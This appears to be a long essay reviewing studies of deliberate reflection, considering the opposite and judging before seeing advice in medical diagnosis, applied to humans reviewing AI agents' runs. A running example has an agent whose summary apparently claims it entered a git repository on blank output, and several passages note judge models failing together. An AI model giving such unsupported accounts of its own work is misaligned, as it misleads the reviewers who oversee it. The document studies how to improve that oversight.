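Telling people to be careful is easier than giving them a course, but it seems to do no more good. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) asked 96 medical residents to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as they could without making mistakes. A year later, they asked 108 other residents to be careful, thorough and reflective with the same number of cases. The second group took 89 seconds per case, compared with 69 for the first, and got 45.0% of their diagnoses right, compared with 44.5%.

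The two groups came from different years, so they may have differed in ability. But wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than correct ones in both groups. Long deliberation may mean that the physician is struggling with a case rather than being careful.

A prompt can also include instructions for using the extra time. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW in a randomised trial. Participants given the checklist saw four questions after each of ten cases: Are you sure? What is lacking? Could the opposite be true? What would the worst case be? They solved an average of 2.8 cases, compared with 3.1 for participants without the checklist. Four of 37 participants with the checklist solved the case that tested diagnostic momentum, as did 3 of 37 without it.

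About three quarters of the people who started this online trial gave incomplete or unusable answers, which left only 76 participants. The checklist group wasn't reliably slower, so some participants may have clicked through the questions without thinking about them. Doctors interviewed separately liked the tool, and the researchers thought it made the doctors' reasoning more careful, so a procedure can seem useful even when it doesn't improve answers.

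*Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman et al., 2024) would predict these results, since it attributes errors to missing knowledge, which slowing down does not supply. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that someone who slows down without a specific question may just read the same misleading account more slowly.

### Listing the evidence for and against

*Deliberate reflection* gives people a more specific task. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps:

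1. Read the case and write down an initial diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings one would expect with this diagnosis but that are absent.
5. Name alternative diagnoses and make the same three lists for each.
6. Compare the lists and choose a final diagnosis.

The fourth step is easy to skip, because nothing in the case draws attention to a missing finding. The fifth matters because the same finding can support several diagnoses, and a physician who considers only one may take the finding as proof of it.

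Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether structured reflection could undo errors caused by a recent case. Second-year residents tended to misdiagnose new cases that resembled ones they had just seen. Both they and first-year residents became more accurate when they then reflected on the findings. This suggests that people can undo a first impression by reviewing the evidence systematically. But reflection always came after the initial diagnosis, so an unstructured second look might also have helped.

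The experiment on skin conditions had a better comparison. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 12 photographs of skin lesions to 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to give a diagnosis and rate their confidence. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 of them listed the visual features for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other 28 looked for unrelated medical terms in a word puzzle. Then everyone gave a final diagnosis.

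| | Reflection | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Correct at the end | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Change (percentage points) | +3.8 | −2.1 |
| Confidence at the end | 64.3% | 58.9% |

The paper's main result is that the reflection group finished 11 points ahead, but that group was already more than 5 points ahead before reflecting. Although the initial gap was not statistically significant, a fairer estimate of the benefit is the difference between the two groups' changes, which is 5.9 points, or about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 cases. The puzzle kept students from thinking about the lesions at all, so the experiment doesn't show that the lists work better than free thought.

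Reflection did not improve calibration. Costa Filho and colleagues measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as

(confidence − accuracy) / 100

with both in per cent. Zero is perfect on average, and a positive number means overconfidence. The reflection group scored 0.15 and the puzzle group 0.20, which is not a reliable difference. On the six hardest photographs, students were very overconfident with reflection (0.37) and without it (0.35). A reviewer who has gone through every step may therefore still be far too sure of a wrong verdict, and shouldn't treat the effort as evidence of being right.

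### Reflection needs knowledge to work with

Several experiments with students found no benefit from reflection. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, compared first impressions with a short and a long form of guided reflection. Neither form improved the accuracy of their 186 students. *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* found that reflection phases did not help students learn to diagnose simulated patients, although learning to diagnose is a different aim from correcting an answer.

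Results with more experienced physicians are generally better. Hartigan and colleagues describe a study in which conscious deliberation improved residents' accuracy on complex cases, while students did worse under the same conditions. They suggest that reflection may require enough background knowledge. The skin experiment only partly fits that explanation, since its students did benefit. They were right on 76.8% of the easier photographs with reflection and 60.1% without. On the harder photographs, the figures were 22.7% and 16.7%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. However, the researchers sorted the photographs by difficulty after seeing the answers, and the reflection group had started out ahead.

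Knowledge plausibly matters, because a physician has to recognise evidence against a diagnosis before listing it. Mamede and colleagues also found in their later trial that residents who had studied similar diseases were better at resisting the influence of a misleading recent case.

*From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of teaching in orthopaedics, describes a study of a situation similar to reading an agent's summary. In the study, 79 third-year residents diagnosed written cases that came with a referral diagnosis. The review reports that reflection reduced acceptance of misleading referral diagnoses from 25.9% to 17.6% and raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0% when the referral diagnosis was correct. This suggests that reflection did not simply make the residents more suspicious of all referral diagnoses.

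### Considering the opposite

In 1984, the social psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a shorter exercise. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in such experiments usually find fault with the study that contradicts them, accept the other one, and end up with stronger views.

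Telling some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't prevent the bias. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This largely removed the bias. In a second experiment, considering the opposite also led people to ask more balanced questions when testing an idea about someone's personality.

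Comparing the two instructions may help explain why "be careful" does so little. Most people already believe they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, whereas asking them to imagine the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make.

A reviewer of the git run could ask, "Would I accept this blank line as proof if the agent had reported that it couldn't find the repository?" The reviewer probably would, so the line is poor evidence for either claim.

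Hartigan and colleagues cite work by Hirt and Markman in which considering any other plausible outcome, not just the opposite one, had similar benefits. They also note that there is little evidence for the technique in clinical reasoning. The SLOW checklist included a question about the opposite and didn't improve accuracy, so a brief reminder may not be enough. Findings on opinions about the death penalty may also be a poor guide to technical review, where people are typically less attached to the conclusion.

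### Judging before seeing another opinion

All of these methods are meant to weaken a belief that someone already holds. Another approach is to make people record their own judgement before a stronger opinion can influence it.

Forensic science has a particular need for staged disclosure because context can mislead examiners. In a small 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had declared a match years earlier. The researchers told them, falsely, that the prints came from a well-known case of mistaken identity. Four of the five no longer called them a match. Some forensic scientists therefore recommend a form of staged disclosure called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene mark before seeing the suspect's print. Information about the case comes later, if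 at all, and the examiner has to record any change of mind. The fingerprint experiment didn't measure how many errors staged disclosure prevents.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary medical references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise.

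| Who answered | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% | not reported |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

Overall score and time did not differ reliably between physicians who saw the AI's analysis first and those who made their own judgment first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The trial therefore does not support having people judge first. But the AI was more accurate than the physicians, so there was little benefit in keeping their judgment independent of it. Independence matters much more when an agent's summary rests on a false premise, and the trial did not include deliberately misleading advice.

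It also can't show that physicians reconsidered their reasoning. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis. No group reviewed its answers without AI, so the gain could come from a second look, copying a better answer, or both.

Answering first may not keep people independent either. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared two ways of using PULSE, a medical agent, on 82 difficult hormone disorders. Five junior specialists first diagnosed each case alone, then revised their answers after reading PULSE's output. Another six physicians, three of them residents, had the output from the start.

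Accuracy was similar, with 48% to 56% correct first-choice diagnoses among physicians who answered first and 45% to 62% among those who had PULSE's output throughout. But those who answered first agreed more with PULSE in the end, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.88 between their final diagnoses and PULSE's, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others. One explanation is that a separate revision stage draws physicians' attention to every disagreement and encourages them to resolve it in the AI's favour. But the groups were small and contained different people, so individual differences could also explain the result.

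Recording a reviewer's first judgement may still be useful, because otherwise nobody would know that the reviewer had changed their mind. If a reviewer writes "probably not in the repository" and then approves the run after reading the summary, a colleague can ask why.

### When the reviewer's view pulls the model along

Another risk is that a model asked for a second opinion will repeat the judgment the reviewer has already made. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The system was told to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and in 3% when it had not. Its agreement with the physicians was therefore partly a result of seeing their answers.

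Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the models read an expert's reasoning, the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis rose by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain came from models repeating the expert's list, which contained the right answer. When the models read the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the share fell by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

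Physicians also rated the misleading clinician's proposed next steps and judged that some could have led to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. These models are no longer the latest, and they differ so much that it is hard to predict how a current one would behave.

Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was uncertain, and this recovered much of the lost accuracy. A reviewer can avoid the problem more simply by asking the model first, in a new session, without mentioning their own verdict.

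### Forcing people to engage with AI advice

Interface designers have adapted cognitive forcing to AI advice. In an often-cited 2021 study, Buçinca and colleagues held back an AI's recommendation or made people decide before they saw it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that in single decisions, such measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. Participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

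Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Effort may explain why so many people who review agents accept a plausible plan, since reading 27 steps closely can take longer than they think the check is worth.

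*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to reviewing an agent's run. Its 214 participants reviewed five pieces of office writing, each with the AI's plan and a finished draft. Three contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

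People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who imagined a different step accepted it most often. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the control group. The paper concludes that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", a stronger claim than this comparison supports. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one.

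A second analysis, adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, contradicts the raw averages on two points. The paper reports that examining the assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45), and that people were more accurate on the tasks with errors. The analysis probably predicted inaccurate feedback, and the text mistakenly describes the results as if it predicted accurate feedback. If so, examining the assumptions did help, but only the original data could confirm this.

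Participants found imagining a different step more helpful, even though the group that did so accepted the most faulty work. The doctors who liked the SLOW checklist also judged it more favourably than its accuracy scores justified. A company that chose a review procedure based on its engineers' preferences could easily pick the wrong one.

### Whether a warning causes reconsideration

A lighter method is to warn people instead of making them do an exercise. A 2026 trial tested such warnings on 72 physicians, combining cues about the AI's accuracy with traffic-light ratings from three models. Knowing that an AI is right in, say, 80% of cases gives a physician reason to check its advice, but doesn't show which advice is wrong. A red light on a particular answer does, if the models behind it are accurate.

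If physicians reject bad advice more often when it has a red light, they may have gone back to the patient's findings, or they may have only switched from trusting the advice to trusting the three models behind the light. Better accuracy wouldn't show which happened.

Researchers could test whether physicians are weighing the evidence or just following the red light by putting red lights on some correct advice as well. Suppose physicians reject 70% of the wrong advice that has a red light. If they also reject 70% of the correct advice that has one, they are following the light. If they reject only 20% of the correct advice, they must be using something else, presumably the evidence in the case. Subtracting one rate from the other is the same test that showed some judge models flagged good and bad runs alike.

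The distinction matters more because the lights can be wrong. Separate models can miss the same faults, as when three judgments on one customer-support run mostly failed together. A reviewer who only follows the lights would then approve the run, and would be more confident than before because all three ratings were green.

### A procedure for reviewing an agent's run

These findings suggest a procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The table shows the source of each step and whether researchers have tried it on people who review AI systems' work.

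| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the original request and write down what a correct result must satisfy. | Tested on reviewers of agents. A checklist of requirements, with links to the evidence, saved time but did not help them reject more wrong answers. |
| 2. Look through the actions and their unedited output, and record a provisional verdict before opening the final summary. | Borrowed from medicine and forensic science. The medical trial found no overall benefit from judging first. |
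| 3. Read the summary as a list of claims, and find the output that supports each one. | Partly tested. Reviewers who compared sources did better, but they had chosen to do so themselves. |
| 4. List the assumptions behind the plan, and pick the one on which most later steps depend. | Tested on people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks, by Ghosh and colleagues, with an unclear benefit over no exercise. |
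| 5. For that assumption and one alternative, list the evidence for, against and missing. | Borrowed from medicine, where it helps people who know the subject. |
| 6. Run one check whose result would differ between the two. | Outside feedback helps agents. Live web pages made reviewers faster but not reliably more accurate. |
| 7. Ask a separate model for its opinion without revealing the verdict. | Borrowed from medicine. |
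| 8. Change the verdict only because of a specific output, and keep both verdicts on record. | Borrowed from forensic science and untested on reviewers of agents. |

A reviewer could get lost in a long record during the second step, but a list of the commands and the files they changed would give an overview without the agent's conclusions.

In the git run, the assumption to pick at the fourth step is that the agent had entered the repository. A reviewer who stopped the run at step 22 could then write:

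| | The agent is in the repository | The search failed and the agent is still in /app |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Blank output at step 2 | Blank output at step 2 |
| Evidence against | None | None |
| Expected but missing | The name of the current branch at step 6 | An error from git at step 6 |

The two columns are almost identical, and the record doesn't contain enough to choose between them. The first column alone looks like weak but adequate support for the agent's claim, but the second gives the reviewer a reason to print the current folder's name.

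### What reconsideration costs

In the skin experiment, reflection took three and a half minutes per case and produced one additional correct diagnosis for every 17 cases, or about one per hour of reflection. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis took 57 seconds longer per case than those who saw it first, or 92 seconds longer once the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant. An engineer with ten minutes to approve a website could work through at most two assumptions at three and a half minutes each, which would leave little time to read the run.

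The physicians Stephen Pauker and John Wong wrote in an editorial about the 2010 experiment on availability bias that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical", according to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010). They added that nobody had shown how to tell when a useful shortcut has become a harmful bias. Reviewers of agents have the same difficulty, because a run with a false premise can look like any other, but they can usually tell which actions would be hard to undo.

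People also abandon correct judgements. In the trial with GPT-4, the physicians who answered first could score up to four points per case for their final diagnosis and next steps. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The increases totalled 102 points and the decreases 13, but this net gain depended on the advice usually being right. In the PULSE experiment, physicians also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, although all five who answered first gained overall. If the second opinion is an agent's false summary, a reviewer who gives up a correct doubt ends up with a worse judgement.

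The balance also depends on how many runs are bad. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 10 of them and approves all 80 good runs. If the reviewer then follows the full procedure for every run, catching 3 more errors but wrongly rejecting 4 good runs, the number of correct verdicts falls from 90 to 89. The change could still be worthwhile if missing those 3 errors would do more harm than rejecting the 4 good runs. But even at three and a half minutes per run, the extra work would take nearly six hours, or about two hours for each additional error caught.
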